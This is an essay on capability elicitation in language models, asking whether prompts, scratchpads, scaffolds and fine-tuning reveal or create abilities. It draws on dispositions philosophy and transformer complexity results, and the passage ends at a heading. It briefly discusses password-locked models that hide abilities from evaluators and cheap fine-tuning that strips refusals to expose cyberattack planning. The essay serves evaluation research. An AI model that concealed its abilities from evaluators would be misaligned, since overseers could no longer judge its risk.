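# When the Elicitation Method Creates the Capability It Claims to Measure

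## How a test can produce the ability it is meant to detect

Capability elicitation means bringing out what a language model can do. The companies, government institutes and academics who test these models usually word the question carefully, let the model write out its working, connect it to a calculator or a web browser, or train it a little further on examples of the task. Any of these steps can supply part of the ability that the evaluators then credit to the model.

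An invented example from a school works the same way. A pupil cannot do long division. His teacher gives him a worksheet for 952 ÷ 7, with boxes to fill and printed instructions to find how many times 7 goes into 9, write that number in the first box, multiply it by 7, subtract, bring down the next digit, and repeat until no digits remain. He fills in the boxes and gets 136. He does twenty more problems this way, all correctly, and the teacher writes in his report that he can do long division.

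The score shows that the pupil knows his seven times table, can subtract, and can follow instructions without losing his place. But long division is largely the procedure that ties those skills together, and the worksheet gave him that procedure. Anyone who reads the report will expect him to divide 1,316 by 7 on a blank sheet next week, and he won't be able to. Now suppose the girl at the next desk learned division last year and has forgotten only where the remainder goes. She also gets full marks on the same worksheet, and her report is accurate. The teacher can't tell from the marks alone which child can divide.

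Education researchers already guard against this inference when they study people working with AI help. *LLM Support for Mathematical Problem Posing* (2026) compares participants who revise a math problem using Socratic questions with those who receive ready-made alternative wordings. It scores the finished problem as a product, not as evidence that the writer could pose such a problem alone.

### Where help enters a language model

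A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each run, called a forward pass, it uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one of these tokens, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The model's weights are the numbers fixed by training, billions of them in a large model, and they stay the same from one question to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes during a forward pass, so they change with the text.

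Pretraining on a huge body of text produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but often poor at answering questions in the form someone wants. Developers then train it further. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) describes the two usual methods, both of which change the model's weights. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of answers that appear in a set of examples, while reinforcement learning does the same for answers that earn a high reward score.

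The other methods do not change the model's weights. A prompt is the text an evaluator gives the model to start from. A scratchpad, also called a chain of thought, is text the model writes before its answer. It lets the model write down partial results and continue from them, instead of having to reach its answer within the fixed number of operations in a forward pass. A scaffold is software around the model that gives it tools, memory, checks, retries or a fixed procedure. If the scaffold runs the model's code, returns the error message and asks for another attempt, it is doing part of the work of finding mistakes.

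Evaluators can also examine the model's activations instead of its answers. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from activations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes a probe that sorts short first-person statements into ethical violations and harmless acts, using only the activations of the model that processes them. A verbalizer is a language model that takes in activations, usually another model's, and describes them in words. These methods don't help the model answer, but the probe has had its own training and the verbalizer has its own knowledge of the world, so a correct result may come more from the probe or verbalizer than from the activations.

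*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a guide from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes elicitation as an attempt to unlock or enhance a model's latent abilities after training. The techniques it lists include prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it tools and scaffolds, and generating many answers and choosing the best. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. But unlocking an ability is different from enhancing it. A method reveals an ability if the model had it before the test, and creates one if the method itself supplies what the model needs to succeed. A gain equivalent to using twenty times the training compute could come from either or both.

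### Three ways to pass

A successful test is compatible with three states of affairs:

1. The model had the ability and showed it.
2. The model had the ability but needed a cue, or a different format, before it could show it.
3. The method supplied the ability.

Grammar tests demonstrate the need for a cue. An evaluator can show a model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask whether sentence 1 or 2 is better, or can check which sentence the model assigns the higher probability. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compared these two methods and found that asking gave lower scores. A model can therefore track subject-verb agreement and still answer a question about it incorrectly.

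Researchers have also built the cued case deliberately. For *The Elicitation Game*, they trained models to hide an ability until the prompt contains a password, then tested elicitation techniques on them. Without the password, such a model fails much like one that never had the ability. Fine-tuning can surface a latent ability or teach a new one, and Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that the two cases can start from identical scores. They can also end with similar scores. Li and Liu therefore reject the common habit of judging by the method's name, which treats supervised fine-tuning as imitation and reinforcement learning as discovery. They ask instead whether the training made behavior the model could already produce in practice more likely, or put new behavior within its reach.

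Whether help creates the ability also depends on which ability the test is meant to measure. *Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities* (2025), from NCME, the American professional body for educational measurement, gives the example of a student with a severe visual impairment who takes a history exam while someone reads the questions aloud. The exam still measures the student's knowledge of history. In a reading exam, the same person would be doing the student's work. Test publishers have names for these two kinds of help. PAR's *Testing clients with disabilities* (2023) uses "accommodation" for help that leaves what the test measures unchanged and "modification" for help that may alter it. Similarly, a model can use a calculator in a test of its physics without changing what the test measures, but not in a test of its arithmetic.

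So evaluators have to say what they are trying to measure. In social science, a capability is a construct, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains as a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, nobody can measure directly. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the named ability. This was the problem with the worksheet, whose marks were accurate but labeled as a measure of the wrong ability.

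Benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions for models, often lack evidence of construct validity, meaning evidence that they measure what they claim to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the articles offered any such evidence. About a fifth of the benchmarks required an output format that can be hard for a model to produce. They recommend measuring the phenomenon and only the phenomenon, which is harder than it sounds because it means avoiding two opposite mistakes.

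### Missing an ability and crediting too much

Evaluators can miss a real ability because the test did not bring it out (under-elicitation), or they can credit the model with work that the method did (over-attribution).

Psychologists and linguists have long used Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence and performance. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, adapt it to machines. Performance is how closely a system's behavior matches some standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite having competence because of panic. Millière and Rathkopf complain that people who study language models worry almost exclusively about performance without competence.

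Not everyone accepts that the distinction between competence and performance applies to language models. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) quotes the linguist Roni Katzir, who holds that a model's behavior directly reflects its competence, so every failure is a failure of competence. The paper itself suggests treating the probabilities a model assigns to sentences as its competence and its answers to prompts as its performance. This works well for grammar, but it is less clear what it would mean for a task such as fixing a large program, where the model has to act, look at the result and act again.

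People who test models for danger worry more about missing an ability than about creating one, because a missed ability can invalidate their conclusions about risk. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that yields an upper bound on how high a model will score on some measure of risk once it is in use, and that bound fails if the test misses an ability. If the concern is what a criminal could do with a model plus a good scaffold, it hardly matters which of the two contributes the skill, since the criminal has both. The distinction matters a great deal when someone credits the skill to the *model* without mentioning the scaffold. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report on AI capabilities, sets a strict standard under which a capability claim with no account of the elicitation behind it is only a claim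 about a testing configuration.

Evaluators often treat a measured score as a lower bound on ability, because more effort might have raised it. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) describes the work of METR, an organization that tests models for dangerous autonomous abilities, in these terms. This reading is sound for the model and scaffold together but not for the model alone, because the scaffold may have supplied some of the skill, and the score may then exceed the best the model could do by itself.

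Taking away a model's scratchpad guards against over-attribution, because the model can no longer borrow anything from it, but it can also hide an ability the model has. Millière and Rathkopf compare this test to asking a student to solve a math problem in her head when she would have solved it at once with pen and paper. On their view, the scratchpad removes a bottleneck that kept the model from showing a competence it already had. One could object that the extra steps are computation that a forward pass could not have carried out, which makes the scratchpad look more like part of the ability than a condition for showing it. Their definition does not decide between these readings, because it leaves open what the "ideal conditions" include.

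Worked examples raise the same difficulty. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over sentences with deeply nested clauses, on which people had outperformed language models. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback that the models had not. When the researcher Andrew Lampinen put a few examples into the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. The earlier comparison probably under-elicited the models. But examples can teach a task as well as show what it requires, and so can the practice trials given to people.

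Hu and Frank offer a useful standard for deciding which help to allow. They argue that removing irrelevant demands makes a test purer, but not necessarily easier. In an arithmetic test, the size of the numbers sets the difficulty, while putting the sum in a story about apples adds a different kind of demand. An evaluator can remove the story and keep the same numbers. Hu and Frank found that irrelevant demands hurt small and lightly trained models most. However, even a purer format can affect scores in other ways. If a model is given two answers to choose from, it doesn't have to produce one itself, and a model that knows nothing can score about 50% by guessing.

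METR (2024) turned a similar idea into working rules. Its guidelines call some failures spurious, such as a bug that cuts off the instructions or a refusal that slight retraining would remove, and let evaluators repair these during the test or even count the run as a success. Other failures are real and must be counted. A failure caused by a missing hint is spurious if one piece of text, added to the prompt for every task, would supply the hint, and real if the model needs a different hint for each task. By that rule the teacher could have told the whole class to check their subtraction, but could not have printed the steps of long division. METR offers the categories as informed guesses that it had not tested by experiment, and its *Autonomy evals guide* concedes that misclassified failures can push the result too low or too high.

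### Why reasoning and introspection are harder

For many abilities, how a model reaches the answer hardly matters. If a model consistently translates Polish contracts correctly, including ones written after its training, then it can translate Polish contracts. Reasoning and introspection are different because both words refer partly to how the answer is produced.

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it, so two systems could behave exactly alike while only one of them is intelligent. Definitions of reasoning also tend to focus on process. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) collects several and finds that they describe a process of thinking logically or systematically, but says it remains unclear what people mean by the word.

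*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines reasoning as a search through intermediate steps, in which both the next step and the decision to stop depend on what has come up so far. Two processes that need less computation can also produce a right answer. One is memorization. On a benchmark question, a model may correctly name the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof because its training text included the definition of "appeal to ignorance". The other is association, which the paper calls comprehension. Asked where Sammy should go to find people, a model can pick "populated areas" because the words belong together. Whether a question requires reasoning can also depend on how many similar ones the model has seen. It may have to reason about a type of school math problem after seeing three examples, but answer by habit after seeing ten thousand.

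*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine models on genuine riddles and on questions that look like riddles but have a plain, literal answer. The models averaged 84.9% on the genuine riddles and 50.7% on the look-alikes. The genuine riddles were probably in the training data, so the models may have recalled the answers. They may also have reasoned about both kinds of question but favored clever answers too strongly. A prompt that raised the score on the genuine riddles would therefore not necessarily have brought out any reasoning.

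A model need not reason as people do to be competent. Millière and Rathkopf warn against dismissing a method because it is not human. They say that a giant table of stored sums is not competence at addition because it fails on new sums, but that an unfamiliar procedure that works in general could be.

A correct answer is even weaker evidence of introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for a model's report about its own internal state, which *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) has since adopted. The report must be accurate. It must also be grounded, meaning that it would change if the state changed. A model that describes itself as a transformer, the standard type of network behind language models, is accurate but may have learned the sentence in training. The state must influence the report internally,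 which rules out a model inferring its state by rereading its own earlier text. Finally, the report must come from an internal representation of being in that state. If researchers ask a model what it is thinking about while stimulating the part of the network that favors the word "love," it may begin "I am thinking about" and then produce "love" because that word is now the likeliest, so the report can be true without the model having noticed its own state.

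Researchers disagree about how much of this to require. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) mainly requires a causal chain from the state to the report, and accepts a case in which a model inferred its own temperature setting from text it had written. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) objects that any outsider could have read the same text and drawn the same inference. It requires privileged access, meaning that the model's way of finding out about the state must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

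Singh and colleagues think that even privileged access is not enough for introspection. They imagine a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grow larger than some threshold. The rule has access to the model's activations and would detect tampering reliably, but it doesn't monitor anything in the sense people mean when they talk about introspection. Training a model to report tampering might install just this kind of rule, so they tested tampering detection on models that had not been fine-tuned for it.

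## What it means to say that a model has a capability

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin argue against what they take to be the working definition in machine learning, that a model has a capability if it succeeds reliably under some conditions, such as a particular prompt and way of sampling answers. In their example, a model is told to answer 57 whatever the question, then asked for 23 + 34. It will be right every time without adding, just as a rule can report tampering correctly every time without introspecting.

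### Succeeding when the model tries

Harding and Sharadin's replacement borrows from an old account of human ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives a version in which a person can do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. For Harding and Sharadin, a model can do X if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds at X across a range of test questions whenever it "tries" to do X.

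A language model may have no intentions, so trying is defined by what best explains the output. An answer counts as an attempt at addition if aiming at addition explains it better than alternatives such as repeating a number from the prompt. One way to check is to alter the question. If the question is "What is 23 + 34?", the answer should change when 23 becomes 24 but stay the same when the wording becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" A model that only repeats a 57 planted in the prompt fails the first check, because its answer doesn't change. A wrong answer can pass both checks, because a model can try to add and make a mistake.

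Evaluators who follow this account run many questions under several sets of conditions and discard the outputs that were not attempts. The model has the ability if its remaining outputs reliably succeed under at least one set of conditions. Harding and Sharadin admit that the result is less trustworthy when few outputs remain. They also admit that for some tasks, such as translation, any rewording changes the question, so evaluators may have to examine the model's internals instead.

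The account distinguishes between methods that often share a name. Worked examples in a prompt mostly get the model to try the right task. A scratchpad raises the chance that it succeeds once it tries. Training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly makes it try less often. Harding and Sharadin think the ability usually survives this training, partly because a little further training brings the behavior back.

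But the test for trying detects an answer planted in the prompt more easily than a procedure planted there. If the boy with the long division worksheet is given 959 instead of 952, his answer changes from 136 to 137, and if the same division is worded differently, his answer stays the same. He seems to be trying to divide, he succeeds reliably, and the definition doesn't exclude the worksheet from the permitted conditions. By this analysis, then, he has the capability to do long division.

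A defender could reply that the boy is trying to follow instructions, and that a tester could show this by misprinting one of them. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) uses a similar test on multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. It scores a model on the same task with no help, with correct prerequisite steps, and with incorrect ones. If the incorrect steps push the score below the unaided one, the model was relying on the steps it was given. But this doesn't show that the model lacks the capability, since a pupil who can divide might also trust a misprinted worksheet.

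### The wire that comes alive when touched

Philosophers have faced a similar problem with physical objects. Fragility is a disposition, a property that concerns what a thing would do in certain conditions, even if they never arise. The obvious analysis is that a glass is fragile if it would break when struck.

C. B. Martin published a famous counterexample in 1994. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. In Martin's example, a dead wire is connected to a machine, the electro-fink, that detects any such contact and reacts "by making the wire live for the duration of the contact" (Martin, quoted in *Minkish dispositions*). The conditional is true of the untouched wire, since current would flow if a conductor touched it, but the wire is dead and so lacks the disposition.

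Fine-tuning can work the same way. Suppose a researcher invents a new cipher, and a model's weights contain nothing that would let it decode the cipher. An evaluator's standard procedure is to train any model on 5,000 solved examples of a task before asking the test questions. The training changes the weights so that the model can decode the cipher, and it passes. So even before the training, it was true that the model would pass if the evaluator tested it, although it could not yet decode the cipher.

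The fit is imperfect because Martin's machine reacts to the touch, while the training comes before the questions. The comparison works only if "the test" means the whole procedure. A prompt that teaches the cipher is closer to the machine in that its effect lasts only while the text is in the model's context. The comparison is an illustration, and philosophers of AI have not used it to argue about elicitation. Harding and Sharadin discuss a different case, the mask, in which something blocks a disposition without removing it. Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, use finks, but to work out which system a disposition belongs to.

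David Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, proposed the standard repair. A thing has a disposition only if it already has some intrinsic property, one that belongs to it and not to its surroundings, that would produce the response if the thing kept it long enough during the test. The dead wire has no such property. Lewis also considered a glass that has half of what it needs to break and gains the other half when struck. To exclude this case, he required that the property the glass already has be all that the glass itself must contribute, along with the blow, to cause the breaking.

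This gives the right answer for the cipher. Before training, the model could read and follow patterns, but those abilities were only part of the cause, and training supplied the rest.

Lewis's repair works less well for the models in *The Elicitation Game*, which show an ability only when given a password. Their existing weights are enough to produce the behavior once the password is supplied, so they have the ability under Lewis's analysis. But suppose nobody knows the password, and an evaluator fine-tunes the model instead. Fine-tuning removes whatever blocks the ability, which also changes the model internally. Lewis counts absences as causes, so the absence of the block is part of what caused the success. Taken literally, his analysis then treats unlocking an ability much like teaching one.

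One solution is to look for a part of the network that survives the training. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a view on which a model has a capability for addition if it contains a circuit that can add, even if the circuit is never active. A circuit is a part of the network that carries out a particular computation. On this view, training that only connects an existing circuit to the output would reveal the capability. But someone has to find the circuit first, and even then the trained model may not be using it. Lewis imagines a fragile glass that, when struck, would lose the property that makes it fragile and gain a different one that also makes it fragile. The glass was fragile all along, but its breaking doesn't manifest the fragility it had. Fine-tuning could similarly replace one way of doing a task with another.

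Evaluators can't require that nothing inside a model change during a test, because running a model always produces new activations. Lewis points out that a struck glass would not break without vibrating or deforming. The activations may likewise be the ordinary working of an ability, or they may carry a missing piece of it that the prompt supplied. Lewis's analysis gives no way to tell which.

Some philosophers reject the repair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) reports that Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple conditional. On their view, the wire attached to the machine is disposed to conduct, but it lacks the disposition to conduct *without the machine*. Applied to models, this means that every capability claim should name the help the model received. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman instead ask whether a thing would respond in a suitable proportion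 of cases. Their test would prevent one unusually helpful prompt from establishing an ability, but it would also miss the ability of a password-locked model, which fails on nearly every prompt.

### Being able and being able to learn

Someone who could learn Polish in a year cannot interpret at a Polish court hearing tomorrow. Similarly, the cipher model was able to learn the skill, which may be impressive, but it did not already have it.

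*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. This definition is convenient but misclassifies some cases. A long prompt can teach a model a cipher it didn't know, which would then count as latent, while a capability the model already had would count as absent if it took a short round of training to unlock.

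Harding and Sharadin treat a fine-tuned model as a new model, so its success doesn't directly count as the old model's success. They add that if the fine-tuning took very little computation compared with the original training, that is indirect evidence that the old model already had the ability. They suggest using the amount of computation needed to measure how hard an ability is to elicit. But a little training can convey much of the solution. Telling someone the combination to a safe takes two seconds, and her opening it afterwards doesn't show that she already knew the combination. The evidence should therefore depend on how much of the solution the training conveyed, which Donoway and colleagues try to measure in bits.

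The size of the improvement is a poor guide too. *Position* (2025), which argues that evaluators should state a theory of capability before they test for one, describes a family of models from educational testing that shows why. Each question requires certain skills. Let *η* be 1 if the test-taker has all of them and 0 if any is missing. Then

$$P(\text{correct}) = \begin{cases} 1 - s & \text{if } \eta = 1 \\ g & \text{if } \eta = 0 \end{cases}$$

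where *s* is the chance of a slip and *g* the chance of a lucky guess. The boy can multiply and subtract but doesn't know the order of the steps, so on a blank sheet his chance is *g*. The worksheet supplies the order and his chance jumps to 1 − *s*. A pupil who lacked all three skills and got help with all of them would make exactly the same jump.

### Where the system ends

All of this assumes agreement on what "the model" is. Harding and Sharadin define it as the function that turns a list of tokens into a score for each possible next token. They count everything else, including the software that picks a token from those scores, as part of the test conditions. They regard this as a convention, and suggest that whatever evaluators hold fixed in every test can reasonably count as part of the model. When the scaffold becomes complicated enough, they would call the result a new model.

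Barack and Jaegle draw the boundary more widely. In an example adapted from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, a man with Alzheimer's disease finds his way around Manhattan with the help of a notebook. Without it, he gets lost far more often. Barack and Jaegle conclude that the ability to navigate well belongs to the man, his notebook and the city's street grid together, and that intelligence in general belongs to an agent in its context. To keep the context from including everything, they leave out things needed for every kind of task, such as oxygen. For a language model, this rule would exclude electricity, but a calculator would count as part of the system that does arithmetic.

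Lewis's insistence on intrinsic properties supports the opposite conclusion. He describes Willie, a weakling and a pacifist who is dangerous to mess with because he has a very big brother. Lewis says the disposition that protects Willie belongs to his brother. By that reasoning, a model that passes an arithmetic test by calling a calculator has the ability to use a calculator, but the ability to do arithmetic belongs to the calculator.

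The scratchpad is harder to classify. It relies on a loop that feeds the model's own text back to it, but so does every answer longer than one token. Anyone who excludes the scratchpad for that reason must also deny that the model can write a sentence. Still, an evaluator who wants to know what a single forward pass can do has good reason to exclude the scratchpad.

Sometimes one part of a system limits what the whole system can do. Harding and Sharadin imagine a filter that blocks every harmful output from a model. The filtered system cannot deliver such an output to anyone, but the model can still produce one, and it would reach users if someone removed the filter.

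### Capability as a response to difficulty

In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) argue that capabilities are dispositions, and that measuring one means finding how the chance of success changes as a task becomes more demanding. They write this as *p*(*v* | *π*, *θ*), where *v* is the behavior, *π* the relevant features of the task and *θ* the properties of the system. They add that there is no one correct choice of system to measure, but that evaluators must say which one they are measuring.

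For arithmetic, they suggest varying the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the complexity of the carrying. The evaluator sets these levels before testing, because difficulty inferred from a model's failures could not explain those failures. The result is a curve, or a value taken from it, such as the largest number of steps at which the model usually succeeds.

A benchmark average has been compared to measuring the temperature of a cup of tea with a random set of indicators, including a piece of chocolate that may melt and a hand that may flinch. If five of eight respond, the tea's temperature is reported as "62.5%". The number would tend to rise with hotter tea, but nobody could say what it measured or extend it beyond those indicators. Benchmark scores also combine the effects of the model with those of its instructions, filters and tools. Because benchmarks need questions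 with known answers, they stop working where no person can supply the answers.

Voudouris and colleagues use "elicitation" mainly for attempts to provoke risky behavior with hostile prompts. They object that such attempts sample only a tiny region of possible situations, and so can't distinguish what a model does only under contrived provocation from what it would do across many ordinary situations.

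The notation of Voudouris and colleagues helps sort the ways a method can assist a model. Fine-tuning changes *θ*, so the evaluator alters the model while measuring it. A prompt changes *π*. If the prompt supplies four steps of a six-step problem, the evaluator can record a success on a two-step problem without arguing over who deserves credit for the other four. Tools are harder to classify. Voudouris and colleagues list tool availability as a possible feature of the context, but also say that a model with tools has different capabilities from the same model alone.

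The curve doesn't solve Martin's problem either. An evaluator who measured the dead wire with the machine attached would still get a good graph of current against voltage. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, make the related point that theories treating people's abilities as dispositions inherit some of the problems of the conditional analysis. Voudouris and colleagues require a disposition to rest on properties of the system, but their method can produce a curve without identifying those properties. They also concede that nobody yet has a mature theory of what makes tasks difficult for AI systems.

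### Whether the right notion depends on the purpose

Suppose a model cannot plan a certain kind of cyberattack, but a hobbyist could train it to do so for $200. Someone assessing misuse should treat the attack as within reach, and may not care whether the skill was in the weights before that training. A scientist studying what pretraining teaches cares mainly about whether it was. The two may seem to need different notions of capability.

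Harding and Sharadin's account gives this some support. They describe a man who has memorized which of a set of vases are forgeries. He can't detect forgeries in general, but an auctioneer who sells only those vases can safely employ him. How often a model must succeed also depends on the purpose. A model that solves one equation in a thousand is not competent at mathematics, but one that produces a usable attack plan once in a thousand attempts may already be dangerous.

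However, the assessor's and the scientist's purposes may lead them to ask different questions, but don't change the answer to either one. Once they have agreed on the system, the permitted help and the required success rate, whether the training supplied the skill is a matter of fact for both. Calling both their findings "the model's capability" hides that they asked different questions.

The assessor may also need the scientist's answer. If the hobbyist's training examples contained the whole attack plan, a criminal could get the plan from them without the model, so restricting the model would achieve little. If the examples were only a few harmless exercises that undid the model's training to refuse, the dangerous knowledge was already in the weights, and anyone with a copy could extract it with similar training. An assessor who reports that the model produces the plan after $200 of training,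 and describes the training examples, gives both readers the information they need.

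## Mathematical results on what scratchpads, prompts and probes can add by themselves

An evaluator who knows what help a model received still has to judge how much that help could have contributed. For scratchpads, prompts and probes, this can be partly worked out mathematically. Many of the relevant theorems come from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time, memory or circuitry needed to solve them.

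### Keeping track of five books

Suppose five books stand on a shelf in the order ABCDE, and a model has to name their final order after the moves *s r s r*. Move *s* swaps the first two books. Move *r* puts the first book at the end.

With a scratchpad, the model can write down the order after each move. We assume that each of the 120 possible orders has its own token.

| Forward pass | Order at the end of the text | Move fetched from the list | Order written |
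|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABCDE | *s* | BACDE |
| 2 | BACDE | *r* | ACDEB |
| 3 | ACDEB | *s* | CADEB |
| 4 | CADEB | *r* | ADEBC |

Attention, the mechanism that copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, fetches the next move. The model then looks up the new order in a table of 240 entries (120 orders times two moves) stored in its weights. A list of a thousand moves takes a thousand passes, but each is as easy as the first. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) uses essentially this construction to prove that a transformer with a scratchpad can imitate any finite-state machine. A finite-state machine is a device that reads symbols one at a time and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in.

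Without a scratchpad, a transformer has to compute its answer in one pass through its layers. Each layer computes new activations for every token from the activations of the layer below. A longer input gives each layer more to compute in parallel, but it doesn't add layers, so the number of sequential steps stays the same.

The best the model can do is combine moves in groups. In the first layer, the activations at the second token can represent the joint effect of the first two moves, which is to send the second book to the end. The activations at the fourth token can represent the joint effect of the last two moves, which is the same. In the second layer, the activations at the fourth token can combine these results into "send the second and third books to the end", which turns ABCDE into ADEBC. If each layer combines pairs, four moves take two layers, eight take three and 1,024 take ten.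 A long enough sequence of moves will therefore need more layers than any given model has.

In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured this by training small transformers on a similar puzzle with 60 possible answers. Without a scratchpad, models with two layers tracked about the first 8 moves, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight layers about 110, however long the list was. Models that wrote down every intermediate result got every answer right on lists of up to 128 moves. When the researchers replaced those results with filler or random tokens, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing.

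Some tasks look just as sequential but have a shortcut. To find out whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s (its parity), a model can keep a running answer and flip it at every 1. The shortcut is to count all the 1s at once and check whether the total is odd. Counting doesn't work for the books, because the order of the moves matters. Nobody has found a shortcut for them or proved that none exists.

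### How power grows with the length of the scratchpad

Complexity theorists treat a forward pass as a circuit, a network of simple gates whose depth is the longest path from input to output. In the three classes of problem that matter here, the number of gates may grow only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the input length.

- AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, where a gate may read any number of inputs.
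- TC⁰ also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half their inputs are 1. These let a circuit count.
- NC¹ limits AND and OR gates to two inputs but lets the depth grow with the logarithm of the input length, as it does when a circuit combines moves in pairs.

Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. Most theorists believe that some problems in NC¹ are not in TC⁰ (written TC⁰ ≠ NC¹). The book puzzle is among the hardest problems in NC¹, so if a fixed-depth circuit could solve it for lists of every length, the two classes would be the same.

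Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, study arithmetic modulo a prime number. They assume that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ and that the model stores each number with a precision that grows only logarithmically with input length. For any fixed number of layers, even if the model's width grows polynomially with input length, there is some expression length at which no such transformer can answer every question correctly without writing out its working. But a transformer with five layers and a fixed width can reach the answer at any length if it writes out the working. Feng and colleagues explain the difference through "effective depth", which grows with the length of the scratchpad because the model's output is fed back in as input.

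Merrill and Sabharwal give the general relationship. Let CoT(*t*(*n*)) be the set of problems that some transformer can solve after writing *t*(*n*) tokens, where *n* is the input length. Then

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n).$$

The left side means that *t*(*n*) tokens are enough to imitate *t*(*n*) steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The right side means that an ordinary computer can imitate the transformer with little more memory than it takes to store the scratchpad. The last line of the table below comes from the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

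| Tokens written before the answer | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Only problems in L, which need memory of about log *n* |
| About *n* | Everything a finite-state machine can solve, and more |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems in P, which a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| No limit | Everything a Turing machine can compute |

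*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains why a very short scratchpad adds little. If the model writes only about log *n* tokens for an input of length *n*, it can produce only polynomially many texts, and a shallow circuit can check them all in parallel and keep the one consistent with the model. But with *T* tokens, a transformer can simulate any circuit of *T* gates by writing the output of one gate at a time.

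These results rest on different idealizations. Merrill and Sabharwal's upper limits apply to standard transformers with logarithmic precision. Their constructions require idealized attention and a slightly unusual normalization step, and the one for Turing machines also prevents a token from attending to itself. Li and colleagues fix the precision, which they consider more realistic because real models use 16- or 32-bit numbers, but they allow a different model for each input length.

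In these constructions, the model already contains the procedure, and the scratchpad only stores intermediate results for later steps to build on. The model that tracks the books has the table of moves in its weights, and the model of Li and colleagues has the plan of the circuit in its position encodings, the numbers that mark each token's place in the text. The long division worksheet gave the pupil more help than this, because it also told him which step came next.

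A trained scratchpad might also help because its training examples contain more information than bare answers do. Li and colleagues checked this by giving some models the intermediate results as extra training targets, without letting them write and read back those results during the test. When the task was to combine rearrangements of five items, only the models with a scratchpad did well. Models without one mostly scored about 20%, which is what guessing one of five numbers would give.

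### Which assumptions are still unproved

AI systems settled several famous questions in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, so an older paper's list of open problems may be out of date. TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ was still open in September, when He and colleagues named it as their only unproved assumption, and the major results of the following months don't imply it. Anthropic's November proof that VP ≠ VNP concerns circuits that add and multiply, and the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, whose blog includes *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), explains that it doesn't give the corresponding separation for ordinary circuits. Fortnow also reports a proof that NL = UL, which is an equality between two classes rather than a separation.

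The same is true of OpenAI's proof that L = BPL, which *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) counts among the most important October results. An OpenAI model also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but it did so by finding a faster algorithm. None of these results separates TC⁰ from NC¹, or L from P. Almost every function needs exponentially many gates, but proofs that a specific problem needs large circuits remain weak. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) gives the best established lower bound for general circuits as about 3.1*n* gates, with a recent preprint reporting 3.5*n*.

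At fixed precision, a long enough scratchpad provably adds power. Li and colleagues show that a single pass at fixed precision stays within AC⁰, and mathematicians proved decades ago that AC⁰ circuits cannot compute parity. The argument that the books require a scratchpad at logarithmic precision assumes the unproven conjecture that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, and would fail if someone proved the two equal.

### A prompt can be a program

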